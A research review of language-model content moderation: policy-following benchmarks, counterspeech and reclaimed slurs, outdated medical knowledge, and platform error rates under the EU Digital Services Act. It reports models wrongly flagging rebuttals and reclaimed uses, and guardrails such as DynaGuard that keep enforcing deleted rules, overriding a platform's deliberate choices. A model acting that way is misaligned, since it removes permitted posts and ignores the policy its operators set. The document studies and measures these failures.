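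Past decisions can supply what the policy omits. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two models, Jev and Laya, that return a choice and a probability instead of written text. In one test, half of the Reddit comments broke a rule of their community, and the model had to name the rule or answer that no rule was broken. With the complete rules, Jev was right 52.7 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent it would have scored by always answering "no rules broken". Adding five similar past decisions raised this to 65.1 percent. Past decisions also raised Jev's score from 29.4 to 51.6 percent on sentences that fell under Facebook's 41 hate-speech policies. Laya improved on the Facebook test but got slightly worse on the Reddit one.

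Precedents make a model's decisions more like those of whoever set the precedents, mistakes included. This may explain why Majumdar and colleagues found no advantage in examples over a full policy. Their examples came from Bluesky's moderation service, but they scored the results against labels they had written themselves. When Mazzoni and Failla adapted the test and took the precedents from those labels, Jev's accuracy rose from 84.0 to 86.7 percent.

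Better training in following policies also helps. OpenAI trained its two open gpt-oss-safeguard models to apply whatever policy a developer provides. It recommends them for nuanced subjects, for platforms that lack enough examples to train a classifier, and for work where good explanations matter more than speed. In the main test in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), each model received several policies at once and got credit for a text only if it applied every policy correctly. Given the same policies, the larger model succeeded on 46.3 percent of texts, compared with 32.5 percent for the model it was trained from.

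A score of 46.3 percent can reflect much higher accuracy on each policy. A model that judged 93 percent of texts correctly under each of ten policies would be right under all ten for only 48 percent of texts, if its errors were independent. OpenAI doesn't report how many policies it used. It also didn't vary their length, so the test doesn't show whether a longer policy would have helped.

### Rebuttals and reclaimed slurs

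A model can misapply a good policy by reacting to a forbidden phrase and ignoring how the speaker uses it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested this with replies that repeat a hateful or false claim in order to reject it. GPT-4, the best model they tried, wrongly flagged 9 percent of the replies to hate speech and 10 percent of the replies to misinformation. Quotation marks didn't help, although they ought to make a mention easier to recognize. Among the replies to misinformation, GPT-4 flagged 25 percent of those with quotation marks and 10 percent of those without. Replies that mentioned mRNA, vaccines or the CDC were especially likely to be mistaken for misinformation, so users who corrected false claims about covid were at particular risk of having their replies removed.

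Gligorić and colleagues reduced wrong flags with a fairly simple change to the instruction. They explained the difference between use and mention, stated that mentioning a harmful claim doesn't make a text harmful, gave examples, and had GPT-4 reason step by step. Wrong flags fell to 1.6 percent for hate speech and 4.2 percent for misinformation, though the share of real violations the model caught also fell by about two percentage points. The errors had occurred partly because the original instruction didn't specify how to treat quotations. GPT-4 is long out of date, so its error rates are weak evidence about current models, but a policy should still specify this explicitly.

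Reclaimed slurs are harder because members of a group sometimes use a slur against that group with affection or pride, while the same sentence from an outsider may be abuse. Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's first content rules and later led trust and safety at OpenAI, discussed this example in *Dave Willner on Moderating with AI*, a talk transcribed by Iyer (2024). He argued that it's easy to say members of a community may use their own words, but to apply that rule a platform has to know who the members are and whom they are talking to.

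In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models on 300 posts containing one of three slurs (one racial, one homophobic and one against women). At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. The models agreed poorly with the majority label, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30, and nearly all of them did worse than chance on the racial slur. About 59 percent of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been more accurate than most of the models.

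Some of these failures reflect the design of the test more than the ability of the models. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, but its developers built it to screen requests to chatbots, not social media posts. The annotators also assumed that each post's author belonged to the group. The text often doesn't show this, so a model that doesn't make the same assumption is answering a different question. The models date from around 2024, so the results don't show how well newer ones would do.

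Supplying definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use raised F1 for four of the six systems that could take them and lowered it for the other two. Chance and Chang found that the models started to repeat the definitions' vocabulary in their explanations, whichever verdict they gave. F1 for ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but mostly because the model became more lenient toward both kinds of post. The instruction about use and mention worked better, probably because a rebuttal usually contains evidence that it is a rebuttal, whereas a definition of reclaimed use doesn't give a model any information about who wrote the post.

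### Willner's case for classification

Willner compares debates about moderation values to a nuclear plant's board discussing the color of the bike shed, a topic on which everyone can have an opinion. In his view, platforms fail mainly because people are bad at sorting posts. Moderators can't keep more than five or six pages of policy in mind, they get bored, and they soon work from a rough memory of the rules. A language model can reread hundreds of pages of policy for every post without getting tired.

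His most striking evidence comes from Facebook, where twelve employees who had handled child sexual abuse material for a year decided separately which images to report and "could only agree about 40% of the time". This can't be the average rate of agreement between two employees, because even if the twelve split six against six on every image, 30 of the 66 possible pairs, or 45 percent, would agree. If he meant that all twelve gave the same answer on 40 percent of the images, each of them could have been right about 93 percent of the time, assuming independent errors. That error rate would still be a problem for such a serious decision, but the 40 percent figure doesn't show that the employees had no shared standard.

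Another of his stories has a different explanation. When Facebook first outsourced nudity moderation to India, its rules listed particular things to remove, plus anything else that was "sexually explicit". The moderators began taking down photographs of people kissing and holding hands. They could see what was in the pictures, but Facebook hadn't said what the category covered, so they applied their own norms, which its staff in California didn't share.

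The experiments support part of his case for language models. Gpt-oss-safeguard was more accurate than the model it came from when both applied the same policy, and GPT-4 made fewer mistakes about quotations once it had better instructions. But a large memory doesn't produce agreement by itself. Zhang and colleagues' three judges were all given the complete specification and still disagreed about whether leaving out evolution was inaccurate.

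Willner also reports that GPT-4 matched his decisions more than 90 percent of the time after a week or two of work on the policy text. That is impressive for 2023 technology, but the standard was one man's judgment, and he could keep revising the text until the model's decisions matched his. A platform can reasonably moderate this way, since applying a prescriptive guideline means enforcing somebody's reading of it. The platform must still choose whose reading to enforce, and Kozyreva and colleagues' respondents would not all have made the same choice.

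Willner predicts that as models get better at sorting content, people will fight more about values, because the values a platform adopts will have more effect on what users see.

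## Experiments in which the rule or the facts change

A model that removes a gloating post may be applying the policy in its prompt or repeating what it learned in training about similar posts. Both lead to the same verdict, so testing with a single policy can't distinguish them. The difference matters as soon as the platform edits its policy. To detect this difference, researchers change the policy, keep the content the same, and check whether the verdict changes.

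### Deleting the rule that a post breaks

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, ran a simple version of this test on content that violated a list of written rules. For each item, they deleted only the rules it violated. Suppose rule 7 of a bank's policy bars its chatbot from predicting share prices, and the chatbot predicts one. With rule 7 deleted, no remaining rule forbids the prediction, so the correct verdict becomes "safe".

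When the policy no longer forbade the content, Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, reported no violation in 64 percent of cases, and in 82 percent when it reasoned in writing first. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers trained specifically to apply policies supplied in the prompt, reported no violation in only 36 percent of cases and still reported one in the rest.

When Li and colleagues deleted the whole policy, all three systems labeled nearly everything safe. DynaGuard therefore responded to whether there was a policy, but much less to which rules the policy contained.

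The 64 percent for plain Qwen3-4B is weaker evidence than it looks. With the full policy, its F1 was only 0.27, about half that of the other two, so it probably missed many of the violations. That would leave it fewer verdicts to change when a rule was removed.

In a second test, the researchers reordered the same rules. Each rule applies independently of the others, so the order should make no difference.

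| Model | Safe after deletion | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, other orders | Verdicts that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 82% | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | Not tested | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard was the most accurate model in the original order, but its accuracy fell by more than seven points in the others. GuardReasoner became more accurate, but this should not reassure a platform, because about a third of its verdicts depended on the order, which should have had no effect. Reasoning helped in both tests but did not solve the problem.

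Li and colleagues conclude that specialized training had "eroded" DynaGuard's ability to follow a policy. They may be right, but DynaGuard is only one model, and it differs from the Qwen models in size as well as training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models had similar training and became better at applying policies. The training examples probably explain the different results. Li and colleagues trained their own guardrail on examples that each had a different list of rules, so that the model couldn't memorize one, and required it to cite the number of the violated rule with each "unsafe" verdict.

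A guardrail that keeps enforcing a deleted rule is sometimes useful. If an employee accidentally deletes the rule against death threats, the platform would want the model to keep removing them. But if the platform deliberately decided to allow something, such as a protest slogan, the model would override that decision, and users would keep losing posts that the published rules permit.

Verdicts can also look stable because most posts are harmless under any policy. Majumdar and colleagues checked how many verdicts changed as they added detail to Bluesky's policy. For two models, 95 and 96 percent of the verdicts on randomly chosen posts stayed the same at every level of detail. But the 40 or 50 verdicts that changed for each model outnumbered the violations in the sample. The changes may well have been improvements, since the models had been flagging too much. Still, a high percentage of unchanged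 verdicts is weak evidence that verdicts are stable on the posts a policy is meant to catch.

### One image under several policies

A *policy shift* is a change in policy that reverses the correct verdict on the same content. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolicyShiftBench, a test built around such shifts. It has 265 images and 28 policies. The policies cover seven categories of content and belong to imaginary settings such as a school, a news archive and a game store. All but three of the images get one verdict under at least one policy and the opposite verdict under another.

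The researchers had three models answer yes-or-no questions about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon, and took the majority answer to each question. A program then labeled the image by applying each policy's formula to those answers. No annotator decided whether an image broke a policy, so any reversal in an image's label comes from the policy alone.

Take a newspaper photograph of a soldier lying dead beside his rifle. Let $V$ mean that an image shows real graphic violence, $W$ that it shows a real modern weapon, $N$ that it is a news or historical record, and $S$ that it shows a combat sport. For this photograph, $V$, $W$ and $N$ are true and $S$ is false. The violence policy for general social media has several grounds for removal, and the relevant one is

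$$V \wedge \neg N \wedge \neg S.$$

Because $N$ is true, the condition fails and the photograph stays up. The policy for schools and children removes an image if

$$V \vee W \vee S,$$

among other grounds, and it has no exemption for news. Two of the three conditions hold, so the photograph comes down.

A model that removes every picture of a corpse gets the school right and the social network wrong. A model that keeps every news photograph does the opposite. Each is right half the time without having used the policy. The benchmark's main measure, the Policy Shift Score, gives neither of them any credit. For each image and category, it takes all pairs of prompts whose correct verdicts differ and computes

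$$s = \frac{\text{pairs with both verdicts correct}}{\text{all pairs whose correct verdicts differ}}.$$

The final score, from 0 to 100, is the average of $s$ over all the images and categories that have such pairs. Answering by coin toss would score about 25.

| | Accuracy | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9% | 0.61 | 2.4 |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B | 53.4% | 0.51 | 4.0 |
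| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 0.40 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 0.58 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 0.71 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 0.77 | 72.1 |
| People | 89.0% | 0.90 | Not reported |

Several models did worse than a coin flip, which is possible only because they tended to give the same answer whatever the policy. F1 can also mislead. On a test where half the correct verdicts are "remove", a model that removes everything has an accuracy of 50 percent and an F1 of 0.67. Qwen2.5-VL-3B came close to both figures on one half of the benchmark.

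The table's 89 percent for people and 72 percent for the best model are not directly comparable, because the first is accuracy on single verdicts and the second is the share of pairs with both verdicts right. If people's errors were independent, they would get both sides of a pair right about 79 percent of the time. On single-verdict accuracy, PolicyShiftGuard is 11 points behind people.

Newer models have replaced all the commercial models in the table (GPT-5.4, for example, was followed by GPT-5.6 and then the GPT-6 series), so the scores are a poor guide to what the newest ones can do. Larger models and reasoning models did better within the families that Song and colleagues tested. Reasoning raised one Qwen model's score from 18.6 to 29.8, but it also raised the time per verdict from an eighth of a second to about 13 seconds, which is probably too slow for a platform that screens every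 upload.

### Training a model to follow the policy

PolicyShiftGuard-7B started from a model that scored 4.8. Song and colleagues first trained it on policies whose order and labels they kept shuffling. They then showed it matched pairs, in which one policy forbids an image and another permits the same image. Let $s^{+}$ be the model's score for "remove" under the policy that forbids the image, and $s^{-}$ its score under the policy that permits it. Part of the penalty in training was

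$$\max\big(0,\ m - (s^{+} - s^{-})\big),$$

which disappears only once the first score exceeds the second by a margin $m$. This term mattered a great deal. When the researchers trained on the same pairs without it, average F1 was 0.59 instead of 0.77, and lower than before the extra training. Learning the right answer to each example separately was apparently not enough to make the model compare the image with the rule.

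The improvement is smaller on unfamiliar policies. Half of the benchmark uses 16 policies that also appeared in training, and on these PolicyShiftGuard's accuracy was 86.3 percent, almost as high as people's. On the 12 policies that were not in training, its accuracy fell to 69.9 percent, below Gemini's 78.3 percent, although its Policy Shift Score was still better than Gemini's.

One of the unfamiliar policies, for a bank's identity checks, accepts only pictures of identity documents and bank cards and blocks everything else, including selfies and landscapes. The rule is clear and easy to apply, but it reverses what guardrails usually learn about privacy. PolicyShiftGuard was right on 15.3 percent of the privacy questions in the unfamiliar half and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17.3 percent, while Gemini reached 92.0 percent. The Policy Shift Score probably misses this failure, because that half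 has only one privacy policy, and no image can be allowed under one and blocked under another.

Labels computed by a program can still be debatable. The policy for a game store removes real graphic violence unless the image also contains fictional violence, so the formula removes the photograph of the soldier but would allow it if someone pasted a video game scene into the corner. The policy's written description, however, allows "News/historical records", so a model that followed the description could reasonably keep the photograph and be marked wrong. People who checked a sample of the labels found 95 percent of them reasonable, so such conflicts are probably uncommon. They arise even when the whole policy is written out in logic, because someone has to translate the logic into words for the model.

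Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) changed the image as well as the policy in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*. They used an image editor to alter only the offending part of a picture, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera, and labelled 62 pairs of original and edited images under five policies. The most permissive policy forbids none of the images and the strictest forbids 59 percent, including one of a couple embracing. They found that guardrails trained under one policy did badly under others and lost some of their general ability to follow instructions. To improve on this, they trained SafeGuard-VL by rewarding verdicts that matched the policy in the prompt. A version of it scored only 4.0 on PolicyShiftBench, so success in one test of changing policies doesn't guarantee success in another.

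### A true report that resembles an old hoax

A verdict can also become wrong while the rule stays the same. Mu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *A Large-Scale Comparative Study of Accurate COVID-19 Information versus Misinformation*, give the example of a rumor in early March 2020 that President Trump had covid. It was false then, but he tested positive in October. A rule against false reports of infection would have required removing the post "Trump has covid" in March but leaving it up in October.

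Suppose a model's training data end in June 2020. They contain the rumor and the articles that debunked it, but nothing about the positive test. When somebody posts the news in October, everything the model has learned about that sentence suggests a hoax, so it would treat the post as one. A human moderator who had missed the announcement would make the same mistake, but only until a colleague mentioned it. The model would repeat the mistake on every copy of the news until someone retrained it or put the new fact into its prompt.

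Mu and colleagues ran into this problem when they searched millions of tweets for claims that fact-checkers had debunked. A program that only compares wording would have matched the news from October to the hoax from March, so they counted a tweet only if its author posted it between ten weeks before the debunking and two weeks after.

The time window suits claims that can become true, but many claims can't. About a third of the misinformation in the study was conspiracy theories. A tweet blaming 5G masts for the virus is still wrong three weeks after a fact-check, but the window would miss it. A researcher can accept such losses in return for cleaner data, but a platform would need to judge for each claim whether its truth might change.

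*Time-Aware Datasets are Adaptive Knowledgebases for the New Normal* (Suprem, Vaidya and colleagues, 2022) introduced COVID-TAD, a set of covid tweets collected over 25 months and divided by date. Classifiers trained on the first three months became less and less accurate on later months, and most of those that used only the text ended up close to guessing. Adding 11 other collections of fake news to the training data made the results slightly worse. Classifiers that also used information such as the number of likes and shares declined more slowly, perhaps because false stories spread in similar ways even when their content is new.

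Frequent retraining didn't fix this. When Suprem and colleagues updated a classifier every month, it lost what it had learned earlier, and soon it too was close to guessing. Updating it every two months worked better. The best interval presumably depends on how fast the subject changes and how much labelled data each period supplies.

The experiment mixes several kinds of change. Over the two years, people began to discuss new subjects, such as vaccines and the Omicron variant, and a classifier could fail on those even if no fact had reversed. Most of the labels came from other classifiers trained on fixed collections of fake news, so some of the apparent decline may be in the accuracy of the labels. The models were also small and of a type that is now old. The results show that a classifier can become outdated, but not how fast this happens to a current language model.

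### What models remember of revised medical guidance

Medical guidelines suit newer tests because they have dates and named authors, and each edition replaces the last. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested eight language models on questions from systematic reviews of medical research, including 512 whose answers had changed over time. According to the paper, all eight models had memorized some of the outdated answers.

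A model with outdated knowledge may remove a post for repeating the new advice, or leave up advice that doctors have withdrawn. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a cancer drug, sacituzumab govitecan, that the European Association of Urology's 2024 guideline said doctors could consider. The 2025 guideline dropped it after the US Food and Drug Administration's approval of the drug for that cancer was withdrawn. A model whose knowledge stopped at the 2024 edition could support the old recommendation with evidence that used to be valid, which would make the error harder to notice.

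Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, compared successive editions of guidelines and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about the differences. Each question offered the current recommendation, the one it replaced, two other plausible treatments and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71 percent of the time and the old one 15 percent.

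Accuracy fell gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest it fell because authors have had less time to cite and discuss recent guidance, so it appears less often in the training data. A platform therefore can't assume that a model knows everything published before its cutoff, since the training data may contain very little about advice from the last months before that date.

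When asked for an earlier year's guideline, the models were between a quarter and a little over half as accurate as when asked for current guidance. This is also a problem for a platform that judges old posts by the guidance in force when the user wrote them, because its model has to apply what the agency advised on that day.

In a further test, Guan and colleagues asked whether a recommendation was valid in each year from 2000 to 2026. In the year of the revision, the answers should change from yes to no for the old recommendation and from no to yes for the new one. GPT-5 produced this pattern in fewer than 4 percent of cases. The test is strict because each case requires 54 correct answers. A model that got each answer right 97 percent of the time would produce a perfect set only about one time in five, if its errors were independent. But GPT-5 did far worse than that, and in most cases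 its answers went back and forth between neighboring years.

### Looking up the guidance

The obvious remedy is to let the model search for the current text before it decides. Guan and colleagues connected two models to two systems that search medical literature, ToolUniverse and Biomni. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Guidance asked about | No search | ToolUniverse | Biomni |
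|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Current | 78.1 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | Superseded | 27.4 | 30.9 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5 | Current | 79.7 | 85.3 | 76.6 |
| GPT-5 | Superseded | 37.7 | 51.9 | 43.6 |

Search helped GPT-5 considerably in one combination and made it slightly worse in another. In one failure the paper examines, the model found the right guideline, but a web search then added documents that may have contradicted it, and the model answered wrongly. *Facts Fade Fast* also notes that models sometimes ignore a retrieved text and rely on what they learned in training. Both models in the table are now old, and newer ones probably search better, but better searching wouldn't remove any conflict between the documents.

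Even a model given exactly the right text doesn't always apply it fully. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions. They gave the models the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, and asked for the updated recommendation. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model they tested, recognized the change 98.0 percent of the time, and 91.6 percent of its answers were clinically correct, but only 77.9 percent included the whole revision. The others, for example, left out a condition or gave the recommendation the wrong strength.

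The 91.6 percent is probably the more relevant figure for moderation, because a moderator can often decide whether a post contradicts the guidance without knowing every detail. However, the details that models lose can decide a case. Qwen3-4B, which Zeng and colleagues studied most closely, kept outdated content in 10.7 percent of revisions that changed how strong or certain a recommendation was, compared with 3.0 percent of those that added something new. The advice on masks in 2020 changed in strength, and whether a post contradicted it depended on the difference between "not required" and "should".

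Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence helped somewhat. The share of Qwen3-4B's answers that kept outdated content fell from 5.9 to 4.3 percent, but the share that included the whole revision barely changed. A language model did most of the grading. Two clinicians who checked 300 answers were a little stricter than the language model grader, so the reported gap probably isn't an artifact of automatic grading.

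Errors in finding the right guidance and errors in applying it add up. If a search finds the right guidance 90 percent of the time, and the model then applies it correctly 91.6 percent of the time, the model will apply the right guidance correctly in about 82 percent of cases. Zeng and colleagues tested only the second step, and they point out that choosing the right guideline, and the version that applies at a given time, is a separate problem.

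In moderation, part of that problem isn't technical, because someone has to choose the authority, the place and the date before retrieval can supply the text of the right guidance. If nobody does, the model in practice applies whichever page the search engine ranks as most relevant to the query. In mid-April 2020, when the CDC and WHO disagreed about masks, a model could have applied either agency's page perfectly, and whether a post stayed up would have depended on which page ranked higher.

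A platform can avoid this by giving the system an instruction such as "use the CDC's text as it stood on the day of the post". This turns a static or dynamic reference into a search query, and it requires an archive of dated versions, since an agency's website often shows only the latest one. Somebody also has to monitor the chosen authority, as the drug example shows. The European guideline changed because of a decision in the United States, and between the two events a system that consulted only the European text would have found a recommendation that had lost its basis.

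News is harder to check than a source published in numbered editions. In the first minutes after an announcement that someone has covid, a search may return mainly articles debunking earlier rumors. A cautious system could refer a post to a human reviewer if the post makes a claim about a current event that the search neither confirms nor refutes.

### Relabelling decided cases

Retrieval can also fetch past decisions instead of guidance, as Xiaohongshu's system does with its library of decided cases. In the version Lu and colleagues tested, up to 16 cases vote on a new post, each only if its similarity to the post reaches a threshold set for that case. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a human reviewer, which is sensible for something new.

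Lu and colleagues tested the library on posts that set men and women against each other, sorted into four levels of risk. After the simulated policy change, the library's average precision fell only from 84.6 to 82.9 percent with its cases relabeled. The average precision of a fine-tuned language model fell from 77.2 to 65.1 percent, even though its input included information about the policy.

The library had an advantage in this comparison because it received thousands of corrected labels and the fine-tuned model apparently didn't. The experiment mainly shows that corrected examples conveyed the new exemptions much better than a new description did, which fits the evidence that models often don't adjust their verdicts when the text of a policy changes. But the affected cases have to be relabelled, which would mean about 8,000 of the library's 40,000 cases if the changes were spread evenly.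 Lu and colleagues acknowledge that performance depends on how accurate, complete and up to date the library is.

The experiments didn't test a change in the facts, which could make a library of labelled cases fail badly. Suppose the 16 cases closest to October's post "Trump has covid" are all copies of the hoax from March. All 16 are labelled for removal, so the system removes the true report. After moderators relabel them, the system correctly keeps it. But if the platform then reviews one of the original March posts and wants to judge it by the facts of that month, the system wrongly keeps that post too. The system compares posts by their quoted evidence, main claim, topic, subtopic and type of expression, but not by date. Storing the date of each case and using only cases from the same period would probably fix this.

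A library of labelled cases also depends on a choice of authority, which the moderators made when they labelled the cases. If some moderators had followed the CDC in April 2020 and others the WHO, they would have given opposite labels to posts recommending masks. Whether a new post about masks stayed up would then depend on which group had labelled more of the cases most similar to it.

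## Error rates and audits of moderation systems in use

Experiments on test sets can't show how often a platform's system misjudges its users' posts. Several large platforms now publish error rates, but each rate depends on who reviewed the past decisions and which rules they used to judge which ones were mistakes.

### What Meta counts as a mistake

Meta estimated in January 2025, and repeated in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, blamed the use of automated systems "to scan for all policy violations", according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Meta cut back this scanning to concentrate on severe violations such as terrorism. By August, mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75 percent, according to Meta's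 *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). That figure seems to refer to the number of mistakes rather than the share of removals that were mistaken, and a platform that removes fewer posts will make fewer mistaken removals even if it is no more accurate.

Precision, the share of removals that were correct, avoids this problem. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures, more than 90 percent for Facebook and more than 87 percent for Instagram. At the end of June 2026, Meta put them at around 91 and 92 percent, respectively. Meta also points out that it wrongly removes less than 0.1 percent of everything people post, which is true but not very informative, since most posts are never considered for removal. According to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, wrong removals in the third quarter of 2025 still totaled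 more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram.

Meta's own labellers decide what counts as an error. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that they sample removed posts and label each one as violating Meta's policies or not. Sometimes two people check a post, and a third settles any disagreement. This procedure can find misapplied rules but not flaws in the rules themselves. The moderator who removed the cartoon of Khamenei had followed Meta's guidance, so a labeller following it would have marked the removal as correct.

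A worldwide average of precision, the share of removals that were correct, mostly reflects spam. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) notes that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. Suppose it removes 300 million pieces of content as spam, 92 percent of them correctly, and 8 million posts for violence and incitement, only 60 percent of them correctly. Overall precision would still be 91 percent. Meta measures precision separately for each kind of harm for this reason, but its headline figures are averages.

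Precision doesn't count the violations that a system misses. To measure those, Meta estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content, again from labelled samples. On Instagram, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to better training for reviewers, which changed how they labelled the samples, so the posts themselves may not have changed. Meta has since begun using AI tools to help measure prevalence. If similar models both remove posts and check for missed ones, they may overlook the same violations.

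### Accuracy figures under the Digital Services Act

According to the European Commission's summary, the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires companies to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. For the second half of 2025, they had to use a common template for the first time. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures from eight platforms, which calculated them themselves. Most of the platforms say they moderate on their own initiative under their own terms, even where a post may also be illegal.

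The three measures in the template have a useful relationship. Let $a$ be accuracy, $p$ precision and $r$ recall, the share of violations that the system catches. If a share $v$ of the items checked were violations, the system missed $v(1-r)$ of all items and wrongly flagged $vr(1-p)/p$. Together these make up the errors, $1-a$, so

$$v = \frac{1-a}{(1-r) + r(1-p)/p}.$$

The last column of the table applies this formula, on the assumption that each platform calculated its three figures from the same items.

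| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations among items checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | At most about 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | At most about 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | No possible value |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
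| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | About 75% |
| YouTube | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | About 1% |

The last column suggests that TikTok and Facebook checked different kinds of posts, which may explain why TikTok appears to catch far more violations. Almost everything in TikTok's calculation was a violation, so it probably consisted mostly of posts that people or software had already flagged, and left out violations that nobody noticed. Facebook's figures look more like a sample of ordinary posts. Violations are rare in such a sample, so Facebook can miss 48 percent of them and still have an accuracy that rounds up to 100 percent.

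Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same decisions, because with that precision and recall its accuracy couldn't fall much below 89 percent. Read literally, YouTube's recall means that its software catches about one violation in 670, although YouTube reports 99.96 percent for advertisements. YouTube seems more likely to have defined recall in some unusual way than to have a nearly useless system.

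The law also requires these figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. The requirement does not extend to Farsi, the language of the slogan on which Meta repeatedly changed its position.

Trujillo and colleagues also compared the reports with a public database to which platforms must send a statement of reasons for each moderation decision. Snapchat reported taking 19.8 million actions on its own initiative under its terms, but the database held 0.7 million. X reported 20.9 million but had sent none. So it isn't always clear how many decisions the error rates cover.

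TikTok said that 97.6 percent of its automated decisions in late 2025 were "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today. The same outlet reports that TikTok's EU report for the first half of 2026 listed about 104 million removals, 94.1 percent of them made without human review. If the same share of automated decisions was correct in that period, roughly 2.3 million of those automated removals were wrong by TikTok's own standard.

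### Why a reversal isn't always a mistake

Appeals look like a more independent source, since users rather than companies start them. Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that users in the EU contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal procedures in the DSA's first two years, and that platforms reversed about 30 percent. This reversal rate isn't the error rate for all decisions, because contested decisions are a skewed sample.

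In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy reports that the number of posts Meta acted on for nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. That suggests Meta was removing more innocent posts, but appeals can't be used to work out how many, because willingness to appeal varies a lot between people and groups. Davy argues that somebody has to judge a sample of decisions directly, and complained that Meta hadn't published a measure based on this. Meta has since published one.

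The number of reversals also depends on how easily users can appeal, so a platform could lower it by making the appeal form harder to find. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users effectively challenge moderation decisions (EU Reporter, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

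Even an undisputed reversal can have several causes. The first reviewer may have misapplied a clear rule, the two reviewers may have read an unclear rule differently, or the platform may have changed the rule after the first decision. Meta restores posts that it removed incorrectly "or when circumstances change", so its count of restored posts includes some that were correctly removed at the time.

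Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts in March. In 60 cases, the reviewer misapplied a clear rule. In 20 more, the rule was unclear and a second reviewer would have kept the post. Another 100 posts contained a protest slogan that the rules prohibited. On 1 April the platform decides to allow the slogan, and an auditor then examines all 1,000 removals.

| Why the auditor would keep the post | Under the March policy | Under the April policy |
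|---|---|---|
| Reviewer misapplied a clear rule | 60 | 60 |
| Rule was unclear | 20 | 20 |
| Platform changed the rule | 0 | 100 |
| Measured error rate | 8% | 18% |

The error rate more than doubles although the reviewers' work did not change. A manager who saw only the 18 percent might retrain the reviewers, which would fix at most a third of the errors. The 20 unclear cases need a better definition. For the last 100, the platform needs only to apologize, restore the posts, and check whether the old rule was a mistake. A change in the other direction can make the platform look more accurate than it was, since a stricter rule in April would turn some of March's wrong removals into correct ones.

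To separate the causes, a platform could store the policy version used for each verdict and have auditors judge the post under both that version and the current one. Meta describes precision in terms of labelling "according to our policies", but does not specify whether it means the policies on the day of the removal or on the day of the check.

### Outside reviewers and outside complaints

Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes under the DSA independently of the platforms, judges whether a platform's decision was an error under that platform's own policies, including any exceptions based on human rights. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. Reviewers saw the content in 2,907 of them and disagreed with the platform in 59 percent of those cases.

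In the other 7,378 cases, the platform didn't supply the content and the Centre ruled for the user by default. Counting these would raise the share of overturned decisions to 88 percent, but a default ruling is no evidence that the platform misjudged the post.

| Policy | Removals overturned | Decisions to leave content up overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and crime | 12 of 20 | 138 of 183 |
| Hate speech | 35 of 77 | 1,006 of 1,433 |
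| Misinformation | 0 of 12 | 96 of 310 |
| Restricted goods and services | 65 of 100 | 0 of 19 |

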